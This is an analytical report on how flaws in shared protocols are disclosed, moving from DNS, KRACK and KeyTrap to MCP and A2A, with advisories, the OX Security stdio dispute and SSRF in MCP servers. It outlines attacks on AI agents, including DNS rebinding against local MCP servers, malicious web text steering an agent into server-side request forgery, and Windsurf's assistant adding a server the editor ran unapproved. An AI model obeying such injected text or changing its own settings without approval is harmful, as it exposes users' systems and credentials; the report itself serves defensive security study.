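Mathy Vanhoef of KU Leuven noticed the problem while rereading code from the OpenBSD operating system. Around 14 July 2017, he wrote to the vendors whose products he had tested. He thought he might have found separate programming mistakes until their replies convinced him that the standard was at fault. He brought in CERT/CC, which sent out a broad notice on 28 August. Vanhoef had first planned to publish in August, according to Bekker (2017), but he delayed as the scale of the problem became clear. The announcement came on 16 October, about 94 days after his first letters. CERT/CC's note that day listed 15 affected vendors.

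OpenBSD had released its fix on 30 August, without saying what it was for. Its leader, Theo de Raadt, had complained in July that it was "very discouraging" for a volunteer to write a patch and then hold it back for a month. Vanhoef, who had sent a suggested patch with his report, let OpenBSD release the fix quietly as a compromise. At the time he expected to publish at the end of August, a few days after the patch at most, but the date moved and the patch came out 47 days before publication.

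OpenBSD therefore didn't break an agreement, although people accused it of doing so. Its users were safe sooner, but users of other systems faced the risk that someone would find the flaw by comparing OpenBSD's old and new code. There is no sign that anyone did. Vanhoef later called his decision bad and said that OpenBSD would in future hear about flaws nearer the end of an embargo. CERT/CC's guidance also recommends giving later notice to vendors that won't wait. However, later notice gives a small volunteer project less time to write and test its fix.

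Microsoft also shipped its fix before the announcement, on 10 October, and withheld the explanation. This drew much less criticism. The gap was six days rather than 47, and Windows patches are harder to read than a public change to source code. An embargo that forbids all early patches would be easier to police, but it would also stop vendors with automatic updates from protecting their users.

The repair didn't require a new version of WPA2. Devices only had to stop installing the same key twice, and patched and unpatched devices could still connect to each other. Some access points could also protect unpatched phones by not repeating the third message, though this made connections less reliable. The standards body adopted an official defence within a year. In October 2018 Vanhoef and his colleague Frank Piessens showed how to get around it, using a message meant for devices waking from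 sleep. The next full edition of the Wi-Fi standard came out in February 2021, 40 months after the announcement.

### DNSSEC, 2023 to 2024: testing the patches in private

Several vendors had said in 2008 that only DNSSEC, which lets a resolver check a signature on each answer, would fully fix cache poisoning. But each DNSSEC signature identifies its key by a short tag that several keys can share, and the standard required resolvers to try every matching key with every signature until one worked. An attacker can publish hundreds of keys with the same tag and hundreds of signatures that none of them validates. With 500 keys and 300 signatures, a resolver would have to make 150,000 checks. This attack, called KeyTrap, could stall some popular resolvers for 16 hours with a single packet, according to Shulman (2024), in *KeyTrap Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Exploit Fundamental Design Flaw in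 DNSSEC*.

Haya Shulman and three colleagues at ATHENE, a German research centre, reported KeyTrap to a closed group of DNS specialists on 2 November 2023. The group already existed, which saved weeks. According to the timeline in Cloudflare's *Remediating new DNSSEC resource exhaustion vulnerabilities*, Cloudflare, which runs a large public resolver, received an invitation the next day. Vendors and operators met on 7 November during an IETF conference that many were already attending, then continued in a private chat group hosted by DNS-OARC. They released their patches together on 13 February 2024, 103 days after the report.

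Much of that time went into correcting the proposed patches. The obvious fix was to limit how much checking a resolver will do, but too strict a limit breaks legitimate websites, and too loose a limit still lets an attacker slow the resolver down. The researchers kept attacking the patches and finding weaknesses in them, and ISC thanked them for this help in *BIND 9 Security Release and Multi-Vendor Vulnerability Handling*. The outcome compares well with that of KRACK, where researchers defeated the official defence after it was public.

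Cloudflare had protected its own resolver by 8 December, more than two months before the announcement. It could do this without revealing the flaw because outsiders can't read the code of a hosted service. Companies that ran their own resolvers had to wait for the public release.

ATHENE's announcement, *Serious Vulnerability in the Internet Infrastructure*, overstated the risk when it warned that an attacker could completely disable large parts of the internet. APNIC (2024), the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, quoted this warning and asked, "Really?" Only resolvers that check DNSSEC signatures were at risk, and they served under a third of web users. ATHENE had better support for saying that the patches only limited the harm and that preventing such attacks completely would require changes to the DNSSEC standards, which had not changed when the patches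 came out.

### What the five have in common

In the table, the private period runs from the first known report to a vendor or coordinator until the first public announcement or description of the flaw. Patches that vendors released early without explanation don't end it. The time to a revised standard starts when the private period ends.

| | DNS (2008) | OAuth (2009) | TLS (2009) | WPA2 (2017) | DNSSEC (2023–24) |
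|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controlled the specification** | IETF | An informal group of developers | IETF | IEEE | IETF |
| **Who coordinated** | Kaminsky, Vixie and CERT/CC | The large providers | The finders and ICASI | Vanhoef, then CERT/CC | The finders and a closed group of specialists |
| **Vendors told** | About 150 | At least 4 | No reliable count | At least 15 | The major vendors; no reliable count |
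| **Private period** | 111 days | At least 3 days | About 5 weeks | 94 days | 103 days |
| **How it ended** | Joint patches on the planned date; details leaked 13 days later | An advisory, after a shutdown that hinted at the flaw | Someone else described the flaw in public | Joint announcement, after two early patches | Joint patches |
| **Revised standard** | 6 months | 2 months | 3 months | 40 months for the next full edition | None by the time of the patches |

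Outsiders found the flaw or came close to it in three of the five cases. Rex found the TLS flaw independently, Dossy raised a weakness close to the one in OAuth, and Flake worked out Kaminsky's attack after the patch revealed that a flaw existed. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and because they are among the best known, they may over-represent dramatic outcomes. But they suggest that leaks by vendors are only part of the risk, since the TLS flaw could have become public on the same day in 2009 even if every vendor had kept it secret.

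The DNS case also shows that it is easier to keep a flaw secret before a patch is released than to keep its details secret afterwards. About 150 vendors kept quiet for months when they had a reason to, but the details came out within two weeks once thousands of curious people knew that a serious flaw existed and had a patch to study. Kaminsky could have published enough for administrators to judge the urgency, and in effect had to do so anyway by briefing the sceptics. Withholding the rest gave administrators a useful extra period of nearly two weeks to patch, but a coordinator shouldn't count on a month.

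In every case vendors used a temporary measure before the standard changed, and in most cases one side could apply it alone. A resolver can choose random ports, a website can refuse to renegotiate, and a phone can refuse to reinstall a key. Being able to act alone matters more than an elegant repair, because nobody can make thousands of companies update on the same day. The audience flaw was harder to mitigate because the honest bank couldn't protect itself while other companies' apps followed the old rule.

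Old versions stayed in use wherever people had to install the fix themselves. If the coordinators had waited for everyone to update, they would never have published, so they had to accept that some users would be exposed, although they could influence how many. A hosted service such as Cloudflare's could protect all its users in a few weeks, while SimpleSAMLphp was still dealing with the OAuth flaw after seven years.

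A steward's legal form doesn't predict how quickly it will repair a protocol. The IETF replaced the renegotiation rule in three months but took 25 months to publish the repair for the audience flaw. The renegotiation flaw was already public and couldn't be fixed well without a new rule, whereas the best-connected companies had dealt with the audience flaw before most people heard of it. Public pressure is a plausible explanation for the difference, though the repairs also differed in how much existing software they would disrupt.

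None of the standards bodies ran the private phase of disclosure. The IETF provided a meeting place for the DNSSEC group and the text of three repairs or proposed repairs, but the finders, CERT/CC, ICASI and the vendors' own networks did the coordinating. Coordination usually depended on personal contacts. MIT Technology Review asked what would have happened if Kaminsky had not known the right people, and pointed out that nobody was in charge of fixing flaws in the internet's basic protocols. By 2023 the DNS industry had a standing group that could assemble within a week, and creating it had not required a new owner for the protocol.

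### How far AI protocols resemble these

The older protocols changed slowly. The weak DNS ID dates from the 1980s, and the flaws in TLS and WPA2 had each existed for about 13 years when they came to light. OAuth 1.0 was 18 months old when its flaw was found, making it the closest in age to MCP. A young protocol is easier to repair because fewer products depend on each detail and users expect changes. MCP's maintainers could remove sessions in July 2026, which would be impractical for a feature of DNS. But frequent revisions leave several versions in use at once, and outsiders have had less time to examine new rules. A long embargo makes less sense for a protocol whose next revision may remove the flawed feature or copy it into something new.

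The number of vendors is a larger difference. CERT/CC needed months to reach about 150 makers of DNS software, and missed at least one important vendor. MCP has tens of thousands of listed servers, many written by one person who may no longer maintain them, and no coordinator could survey them all. The practical equivalent of the 2008 list would be the maintainers of the SDKs and of the few server packages that account for most installs, the makers of the main assistants, and the operators of the larger authorization services. Authors of small servers would learn of a flaw on publication day, as the author of dnsmasq in effect did, and would depend on an SDK update already being available.

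AI protocols have one advantage that DNS lacked. A handful of companies run the most popular assistants as online services or update them automatically, so they could protect a large share of users before a flaw is announced, as Cloudflare did. This works only for flaws that can be fixed on the assistant's side.

The greatest difference is what an attacker gains. KeyTrap could make a resolver stop answering, but the resolver would recover. A poisoned DNS entry eventually expires. KRACK required an attacker to be nearby. An agent, by contrast, may hold tokens for a person's mail, files and customer records at once, and anyone on the internet may be able to reach the service that stores those tokens. Patching doesn't cancel a token an attacker has already stolen. In the file-store example, even after A updated its assistant and B its server, a thief with a refresh token could keep getting new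 access tokens until C's authorization server revoked the refresh token.

Of the five cases, only OAuth's involves this kind of delegated access, and its interim measures are the least reassuring. Shorter deadlines and fixed return addresses made new attacks harder but did not affect connections that attackers had already made. For a similar flaw in an AI protocol, the coordinator would have to include the companies that can revoke tokens, even if they have no code to fix, and the advisory would have to list the connections that customers need to cancel. Customers may also need advance warning that their agents will stop working for a while, which is hard to give without revealing that there is a flaw.

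## How are security reports about MCP and A2A handled?

The groups that handled the older flaws relied heavily on personal contacts, but MCP has a written procedure that people without such contacts can follow. Its *Security Policy* tells finders to report vulnerabilities privately through GitHub, on the repository of the specification or of any official SDK.

Take the hypothetical flaw described earlier, an SDK that compares issuers' names too loosely, and suppose a researcher finds it in the Python SDK. The policy leads to these steps:

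1. The researcher files a private report on the Python SDK's repository, which only the maintainers and people they invite can read. Model Context Protocol asks for a description, steps to reproduce the flaw and its potential impact. A suggested fix is optional.
2. The Python maintainers check whether other official SDKs have the same flaw and contact the maintainers of any that might. Many MCP vulnerabilities come from patterns that several SDKs share.
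3. The maintainers of the affected SDKs release their fixes and advisories together, so that one SDK's announcement doesn't expose another's users.
4. GitHub, which is a CVE Numbering Authority, assigns the identifiers.

The policy covers flaws in the specification and the official SDKs, such as those that leak tokens or let one customer access another's data. It excludes some behaviour the project considers intentional, including much of what a local server and its client can do to each other. This exclusion led to a dispute in 2026.

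The procedure is much less detailed for a flaw in the specification. The SDK maintainers "will discuss this with the specification maintainers", and the policy describes no further steps. The normal way to change the specification is through a public proposal, which would reveal the flaw. Step 2 also leaves out companies that wrote their own clients or servers, although they would have to change their software too.

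Such flaws may turn out to be common. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) argues that risks such as one agent's unverified trust in another's output need changes from the design of the protocol onwards, because they aren't isolated problems that can be patched at the endpoints. A procedure organised by repository is better suited to a bug in one library than to these flaws.

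### The Security Interest Group

MCP's Security Interest Group considers reports that don't belong to any one repository and passes them to whoever is responsible for the subject. It also helps people who have filed a private report but can't reach the right maintainer, according to Model Context Protocol.

The group has no stated power to order a fix or set a publication date. A separate authorization group is responsible for OAuth flows and token handling. A mistake about a token's audience falls on the boundary between their responsibilities, so a flaw like the one found in OAuth in 2024 might need both groups.

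Anyone can join the Security Interest Group, which has a public channel on Discord, a chat service, and holds a monthly call. The channel and call are useful for discussing general threats but unsuitable for sharing the details of an unpublished flaw. Model Context Protocol also has private channels for security incidents, but only designated maintainers and community moderators can use them. A company that has to write a fix but employs none of these people would need another way to get the details.

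### From Anthropic's programme to the project's own

In 2025, security reports about MCP went to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Security Policy* for the reference servers, which are example MCP servers, directed people who found flaws to the company's programme on HackerOne, a service that handles vulnerability reports. Anthropic therefore learned of flaws before its rivals did, and this early knowledge is one of the main objections to a steward with its own products.

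Model Context Protocol changed its reporting process in stages. An intermediate version kept the HackerOne programme but limited bounties to SDKs that Anthropic maintained. By early 2026, the project was directing reports about SDKs to its own GitHub repositories. The Java SDK's maintainers also replaced a statement that Anthropic maintained the SDK.

The new arrangement is more neutral, though Anthropic employees who are maintainers still see any report that reaches them in that role. Researchers may have lost the chance to be paid, since the current policy doesn't mention payment. That probably matters little, because few researchers in the survey cited earlier expected payment.

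The policy for the reference servers is more worrying. Their repository no longer accepts vulnerability reports because the servers are educational examples and not ready for production. That description is fair, but developers copy examples, as the Android case showed. Anyone who found a flaw in a reference server would have no obvious place in the project to report it privately.

### One flaw in five SDKs

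Between December 2025 and May 2026, maintainers of five official SDKs published advisories about the same kind of attack, *DNS rebinding*. It targets developers who run an MCP server at a web address on their own machine, often without sign-in because outsiders can't normally reach it.

The developer opens a malicious web page whose domain name at first points to the attacker's server. The attacker then changes the DNS entry so that the name points to the developer's machine. The browser still treats it as the same site, so it lets the page send requests to the local MCP server and read the replies. The attacker can now use every tool the server offers, which may include tools for editing files or running commands.

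The server can detect this because each request includes the site name the browser was using, which the page can't forge. It can also check the request's *origin*, the site whose page sent it. The specification already required this check, according to GCVE's *GHSA-8JXR-PR72-R468* (2026), so this was an implementation flaw. A developer had proposed protection for the TypeScript SDK around mid-2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / modelcontextprotocol/typescript-sdk issues and pull requests*. But the protection was off by default until version 1.24.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail*.

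| SDK | First fixed version | Fix available | Advisory | Days after the first advisories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 1.24.0 | By 2 December 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 0 |
| Python | 1.23.0 | By 2 December 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 0 |
| Go | 1.4.0 | By 19 March 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 120 |
| Java | 1.0.0 | By 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 126 |
| Rust | 1.4.0 | 9 April 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 155 |

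The first two SDKs, TypeScript and Python, evidently coordinated. Arawa's *DNS Rebinding Protection Disabled by Default in Model Context Protocol TypeScript SDK* (2025) shows that GitHub reserved the TypeScript CVE identifier on 28 November 2025. OpenCVE's *DNS Rebinding Protection Disabled by Default in Model Context Protocol Python SDK* (2025) lists the same reservation time, to the millisecond, for the Python identifier.

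The other three SDKs followed months later. Anyone who read the December advisories could have tried the attack on servers built with them, and Rust developers had no fixed version for another 128 days. FIRST warns about this danger when vendors share a flaw. It should have been easy to avoid, since the maintainers only had to see whether each SDK made the check. The policy included the joint release rule by July 2026, so the maintainers may have written it because of this episode, but if it already applied, they didn't follow it.

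The Rust fix also came out 27 days before its advisory. vuln.today's *rmcp CVE-2026-42559* (2026) links to the public code change, which included a function with "dns_rebinding" in its name, so attackers who read the code could tell what it was for. GitHub cautions that unmarked security fixes cause problems for the software's users.

The fix mostly changed a default setting. The Rust SDK now accepts only requests addressed to the local machine, unless the developer lists other names. This blocks the attack but could break a public server whose operator updates without adding its name to the list. The maintainers postponed the origin check that the specification requires. The Python SDK's protection was also incomplete. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* includes a 2026 advisory about an older type of connection that still lacked both checks.

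### How a fix reaches users

When an SDK is fixed, each product built on it has to adopt the fix. Versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the TypeScript SDK could send one client's data to another if a developer reused one server object for several clients. Version 1.26.0 fixed the flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) dates the public record to 4 February 2026. But the mcp-handler package, which relies on the SDK, accepted the vulnerable versions until its own version 1.1.0. Its advisory came out on 1 April, 56 days after the SDK's record, according to GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026). Developers who used mcp-handler then had to update their own products.

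MCP names each version of its specification by date. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) shows that the rules on authorization have changed in every version since the first.

| Version | Authorization rules |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | None; developers chose their own |
| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must name the server for which they want a token |
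| 25 November 2025 | Clients may identify themselves by a web address, the recommended method |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check the issuer's name when a response includes it; the older method of registering clients is deprecated |

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that the TypeScript, Python, Go and C# SDKs supported the latest version of MCP on the day of release, with Rust support in beta. But Anthropic was still adding support across its Claude products that day, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

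A new version of the specification doesn't change a server that someone wrote in early 2025 and never updated. Dhamsania warns that servers from MCP's first year probably rely on assumptions that are no longer part of the specification. There is no count of servers by version, but Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that a scan in late April 2026 found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public internet.

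Kale also argues that the July 2026 revision moved security work from the protocol to individual developers, and not only for handles. If Kale is right, more flaws will be in individual servers, which the project's reporting policy doesn't cover, so the finder will have to contact each developer.

### Removing an unsafe feature

The Agentic AI Foundation notes that MCP had no formal policy for removing features until 2026, so breaking changes could arrive without warning. In March 2025, the project added a feature that let software send several messages in a batch, then removed it that June. But large companies that use MCP complained that supporting old versions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt". *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) proposed a compromise, which the project adopted.

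A feature now has to remain *deprecated*, meaning still available but due for removal, for at least twelve months after a version of the specification first marks it that way. Features deprecated on 28 July 2026 therefore can't be removed before 28 July 2027, and the core maintainers may keep them longer. The main SDKs must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn developers when a program uses one.

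The core maintainers can shorten the deprecation period to 90 days if a feature poses an active security risk, shown by a published advisory or documented attacks, and the risk cannot be reduced while keeping the feature. The shorter period is therefore available only once the flaw is public. It starts only when a new version marks the feature as deprecated, and the gaps between versions have ranged from 84 to 245 days. The maintainers could publish a version early, but the policy describes no emergency procedure for doing so.

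This matters less than it might seem, because many repairs add a rule instead of removing a feature. For example, the check on the issuer's name took effect as soon as the July version came out. The policy also did not stop the maintainers from removing sessions outright in that version.

An SDK may keep the code for a removed feature, though, to support earlier versions of the specification. Two of the Python SDK's advisories in 2026 concerned sessions, and one of the flaws let anyone who learned a session's identifier send requests in that session, whatever access token they had. Companies whose software still uses sessions need that fix even though the current specification no longer includes sessions.

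The timetable isn't always clear either. Delimarsky's policy allowed HTTP+SSE, an older way of connecting to servers, to be removed three months after the policy became final, but the July announcement promised a year.

### What A2A leaves to developers

A2A's main repository contains a security policy, which the project's Technical Steering Committee can change. Finders also need to know which flaws the project is responsible for. A2A's *Security Guide* defines the role of its .NET library narrowly. The library formats messages and tracks tasks, while application developers are responsible for authentication, authorization, encrypted connections and keeping customers' data apart. If an agent built with the library showed one customer another's tasks, the guide suggests that the agent's developer would have to fix it.

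MCP's policy treats access to another customer's data as a vulnerability if an SDK causes it, and the TypeScript leak received a CVE on that basis. A2A divides responsibility more clearly, but its approach could leave many developers to make the same mistake separately. A safer default in the library would protect them all, as one eventually did against DNS rebinding.

### Measured against the guidance

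The table compares MCP's policy, as its website summarises it, with the advice from CERT/CC, FIRST, CISA and OpenSSF described earlier.

| Recommended practice | MCP's policy |
|---|---|
| A private way to report | Present |
| A reply within a fixed time | Unstated |
| A search for the same flaw elsewhere | Present for official SDKs; unstated for other software |
| An agreed embargo | Unstated, apart from joint release by the affected SDKs |
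| Early notice to outside companies that must write a fix | Unstated |
| A CVE identifier | Present |
| A promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith | Unstated |
| A way to challenge a rejection | Unstated |

Stating a response time would be the easiest improvement, and a volunteer project could reasonably promise a reply within a week. Without one, finders can't tell whether the maintainers are working on the flaw or have missed the report. Agreeing on an embargo early would also help. The researcher felixbillieres published the full details of a flaw in the Python and TypeScript SDKs before a patch was public, and gave the lack of an embargo as one reason.

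Early notice is harder because some companies already get it informally. The core maintainers may learn of a specification flaw through their roles in the project, and the policy doesn't explicitly bar them from telling their employers' product teams. A company that makes authorization servers but employs no maintainer might not learn of the flaw until it is published, even if the company has to write part of the fix.

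There is also no stated way to appeal if the maintainers reject a report. The Security Interest Group can help a finder reach the right person but can't overrule that person. By contrast, A2A's committee could overrule a maintainer by majority vote.

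## Who decides whether a reported behaviour is a flaw?

When a finder and a maintainer disagree about whether something is a vulnerability, the maintainer usually prevails, because the shared code stays unchanged. Two MCP cases from 2026 show how this works. In the first, a security company wanted a change in the official SDKs and Anthropic refused. In the second, five unrelated organisations accepted reports of the same mistake and fixed their own servers, which left open whether the protocol had contributed to the mistake.

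### The stdio dispute

A client and a server on the same machine usually communicate over *stdio* (standard input and output), a basic channel for passing text between programs. To start the server, the client reads a command from its settings, and the SDK passes that command to the operating system. If the command starts a program that isn't an MCP server, the client gets an error, but only after the command has run.

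This is harmless if the user chose the command, but dangerous if a stranger can. OX Security, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, came across the problem in GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let people configure their own stdio servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's researchers first suspected a LangChain library that the tool used, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP code.

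The main events were:

- **9 December 2025:** Anthropic hands MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation.
- **7 January 2026:** OX contacts Anthropic.
- **11 January:** OX reports the problem to LangFlow, a tool owned by IBM for building AI workflows.
- **18 March:** LangFlow's maintainers first acknowledge the report directly, after 66 days.
- **Mid-April:** OX publishes its findings.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four remedies that OX proposed. The SDKs could run only commands that a developer has listed in advance, block high-risk programs by default, or require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using commands that can vary. Marketplaces for MCP servers could also demand a signed security description from an identified developer.

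Anthropic answered that starting a command was an explicit part of how stdio servers work, and said it believed that "this design does represent a secure default". LangChain and FastMCP, whose libraries build on MCP, gave similar answers. According to OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, Anthropic did not object when OX announced that it would publish, so no embargo applied. Anthropic did change its security guidance to recommend using stdio adapters with caution.

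ITPro quotes a different reply, in which Anthropic rejected a report because the user has to approve a change to a file. That reason fits a coding assistant that edits its own settings better than it fits the SDK, so Anthropic was probably answering another of OX's reports.

### What OX found, and how it counted

OX made more than 30 disclosures to the makers of affected products. Its summary lists ten products with CVE identifiers, nine rated critical and one high. Two of them, Bisheng and Jaaz, share an identifier, presumably by mistake. None of the ten is an MCP SDK. OX marked only LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reported more than ten patched vulnerabilities, but OX's list doesn't support that figure.

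The two large numbers in OX's headline are weaker. The "150M+ downloads" seem to combine 73 million for the official Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, figures that flyingpenguin takes from OX's full report. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so one installation may be counted twice. The total also includes products that never let a stranger choose a command.

The other headline number is "up to 200K servers". OX found 7,374 publicly accessible servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet, but its summary doesn't explain how it reached a total 27 times as large. *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, then raised this to more than 200,000 public servers.

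OX's practical tests are better evidence. Its researchers showed the danger was real by running commands on six live services with paying customers. They also submitted a harmless test server to 11 MCP marketplaces, and nine published it. That result is a good reason to check marketplaces, but it is weak evidence about stdio, since any malicious program can do damage once someone downloads and runs it.

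OX had a commercial interest in the result, and it announced with its findings that its products now detect risky stdio settings. Some other commentators had interests too. Flyingpenguin promotes a security gateway as the solution, and Ben Hirschberg, OX's most thorough critic, is the technology chief of ARMO, which sells security monitoring.

### Anthropic answered for a protocol it had given away

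MCP had been in the foundation for 29 days when OX Security made its report. Anthropic's refusal therefore also came after the handover, although its exact date isn't public. Tom's Hardware mentioned the handover but described the decision as Anthropic's. OX also attributed the decision to Anthropic and called it the protocol's maintainer, without mentioning the core maintainers or the foundation.

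OX had some reason to write to Anthropic. Anthropic employed the leaders of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, and in February 2026 the security policy for the project's reference servers still listed Anthropic as their maintainer. But by then the steward was the MCP project, whose core maintainers came from several companies. The published accounts don't make clear whether the person who replied spoke for Anthropic or for the project. If the project was refusing, it should have said so and named the people who decided.

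### The trust-boundary argument

A *trust boundary* is the point at which software must stop treating its input as safe. The Model Context Protocol reporting policy puts the client and its local server on the same side of it. They may run with the same privileges, so the SDK doesn't protect either from the other. A malicious server can already run code because the client started it, and a malicious client already controls the server. A report stays in scope if an attacker can reach the same SDK code over a remote connection, or can escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment for running software. The policy states that stdio itself is not a sandbox.

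OX's main examples don't quite fit this rule. The attacker was an outsider, rather than the client or the server, who had reached the setting that determines which command runs. Anyone who rejects OX's report also has to argue that the application's maker is responsible for guarding that setting.

Hirschberg (2026) makes that argument in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*. Many developer tools run text from a file as a command. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code, has had a launch file much like MCP's since about 2015. Git, which tracks changes to source code, runs scripts from a "hooks" folder. In 2024 someone found that a malicious project could write into that folder while a user was copying the project. That flaw received a CVE because outsiders could write to the folder, but running scripts from it remained a normal feature.

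This is convincing for a product like LangFlow. Anyone could obtain a LangFlow session token without logging in and then change the launch settings, and OX found 915 copies on the public internet. The SDK receives the same text whether a developer wrote it into the program or a stranger typed it into a web form, so only LangFlow could distinguish the two. Smimite, who audited an MCP server after reading OX's advisory, also concluded that the finding was narrower than its headline, applying to clients that accept launch settings from people they shouldn't trust.

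The argument is weaker when several people share a product. Archestra's *MCP STDIO Command Injection* points out that stdio relies on having one trusted caller and cannot detect a second user. A developer who moves a desktop tool to a shared web service can lose the original protection without changing any MCP code.

AI agents weaken it further. Hirschberg concedes that the safety of these files depended on a person reading them before a tool acts on them. An agent can read a malicious web page and then edit the file itself. OX showed this in the code editor Windsurf. Its AI assistant added a new server to the settings, and the editor ran the command without asking the user. The makers of Cursor, a similar editor, replied that their users must first accept the edit. Both editors used MCP, so the approval step seems to have mattered more than the SDK.

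Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable", but it requires a client that lets users add a local server with one click to show the whole command, warn that it could be dangerous and wait for the user to approve it. Hirschberg suggests going further and copying direnv, which asks for approval again whenever its settings file changes. That would deal with an agent's edits without limiting which servers people can use.

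### The safe-default argument

OX responds that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, OX's research team lead, told bdtechtalks that the SDK could block arbitrary commands unless a developer set a flag whose name made the risk plain. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives sample code for such a flag. OX claimed that one such change would instantly protect every product built on the SDKs.

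OX's own cases are a good test of that claim.

| Product | What went wrong | Would a flag have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Letta, a platform for AI agents | The interface offered only remote connections, but the service also accepted stdio | Quite possibly, if its developers hadn't meant to offer stdio to customers |
| LangFlow | Strangers could change the launch settings without logging in | Probably not; adding servers was a feature, so its developers would have set the flag |
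| Flowise, a tool for building AI agents | It allowed only certain programs, but one of them could run other commands | No; its developers already knew of the risk and had tried to filter it |
| Windsurf | The AI assistant changed the settings and the editor ran the new command | Probably not; an editor has to start whatever servers its user adds |

A flag would mainly protect products whose developers never intended to let users choose commands. It would also make risky code easy for reviewers to find. It would protect a product only after the vendor adopted the new SDK.

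Flowise's developers tried to filter commands, but OX got past the filter in one step. The case has been used to show that developers can't be relied on to filter commands, but it is also evidence against OX's proposal for an approved list of programs in the SDK. OX got past the filter with a program that developers commonly use to start MCP servers, so a general list would probably have had to include it.

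Requiring a flag would also break existing programs. The SDK can't distinguish a fixed command from a variable one, so every program that starts a local server would stop working until its developer added either the flag or a list registered in advance. If nearly all of them set the flag to get their software running again, it would soon mean little.

The MCP project has changed an unsafe default before. Its SDKs left DNS rebinding protection off by default, and the maintainers treated that as a vulnerability. However, the specification already required that protection, and it had no equivalent rule about who may choose a command.

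Anthropic was therefore right not to call the SDK's behaviour a vulnerability, but that didn't settle whether the SDK should change. Maintainers can reject a vulnerability report and still accept its suggestion as *hardening*, an improvement that makes mistakes less likely or less harmful. Adding a separate function for commands that come from users, with a prominent warning, would not have broken existing software. A sentence advising caution took less work, but it would have reached only the developers who read it.

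Anthropic would have borne part of the burden of a breaking change, which gave it a reason to refuse. But a steward with no products of its own might well have refused too, so the refusal isn't good evidence of bias.

### Five servers with the same mistake

In the second case, nobody disputed that there was a flaw. In October 2026, Stanciuc reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed *server-side request forgery* flaws in their MCP servers. In this attack, someone tricks a server into fetching an address the attacker chooses. The server may be inside a company's network, where it can reach systems that the attacker can't. With an MCP server, the attacker may not need an account, because malicious text in something the agent reads can make the agent pass the address to the server.

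Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported all five:

- **Google:** A server that connects agents to databases didn't check where its requests or redirects led. The flaw is CVE-2026-14540, with a severity of 8.0 out of 10, and affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0.
- **JPMorgan Chase:** One tool in a server for searching documentation checked each address against an approved list, but the tool beside it fetched anything.
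- **Weaviate:** This database company limited one module's address settings to Google's own services.
- **DINUM:** The French government's digital directorate repaired its server for the national open-data platform.
- **Tangerang:** The Indonesian city's government repaired its own MCP server.

Google's public advisory confirms its flaw and credits Mohiuddin. Much of the detail about the others comes from his own account.

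In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it. He considered the five reports a confirmation. They make it unlikely that one faulty library was responsible, but they are weak evidence that MCP was, because the prediction would also have come true if the cause were a common mistake among web developers. CloudSEK cites a BlueRock Security analysis that found request forgery in 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers, or roughly 2,600. Even if the true rate were only 1%, about 70 of those servers would have the problem, and a diligent researcher could easily find five from well-known organisations.

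A better test would compare MCP servers with other web software that fetches URLs for its users. If the MCP servers had the flaw much more often, the protocol or its examples would be a likely cause. BlueRock's figure has no such comparison group. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* covers the same mistake in Microsoft's MarkItDown and in a server for Atlassian's products, and calls request forgery an old web vulnerability "in new packaging".

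The JPMorgan case is the most informative of the five. Its developers had copied the server from an Amazon project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller, so their own changes introduced the flaw. They had also written the right check for the neighbouring tool. They evidently knew the rule but forgot to apply it, and a sentence in the specification might not have prevented that.

### When a repeated mistake belongs to the specification

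Mohiuddin, writing as Syed, asked for written rules in a draft submitted to the IETF, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026). The draft proposes that a server must check an address at the moment it connects, repeat the check after every redirect, and treat everything an agent sends as untrusted. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one had no official standing. It was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

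Syed found a real gap in MCP's security guidance, but it is smaller than the draft describes. The draft wrongly claims that the MCP specification has no binding security requirements. The authorization rules contain many, and the project's security guidance covers request forgery in some detail. But that guidance deals with addresses that clients fetch during sign-in and that authorization servers fetch to identify a client. It has no rule for an address that an agent passes to a server's tool, which is where the five organisations went wrong.

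Not every such gap is a specification flaw, even though all five servers could have followed MCP's rules and still been vulnerable. For example, Akamai found flaws in three database servers for MCP, including failures to check text before using it in a database query. MCP has no rule against that either, but nobody would expect a protocol for connecting AI applications to list every known programming error.

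A more useful question is whether one vendor can remove the danger alone. In the OAuth audience case, the honest bank couldn't, because the mistake was in other companies' apps, so only a common rule could fix it. But each of Mohiuddin's five organisations could repair its own server without asking anyone, and so could LangFlow.

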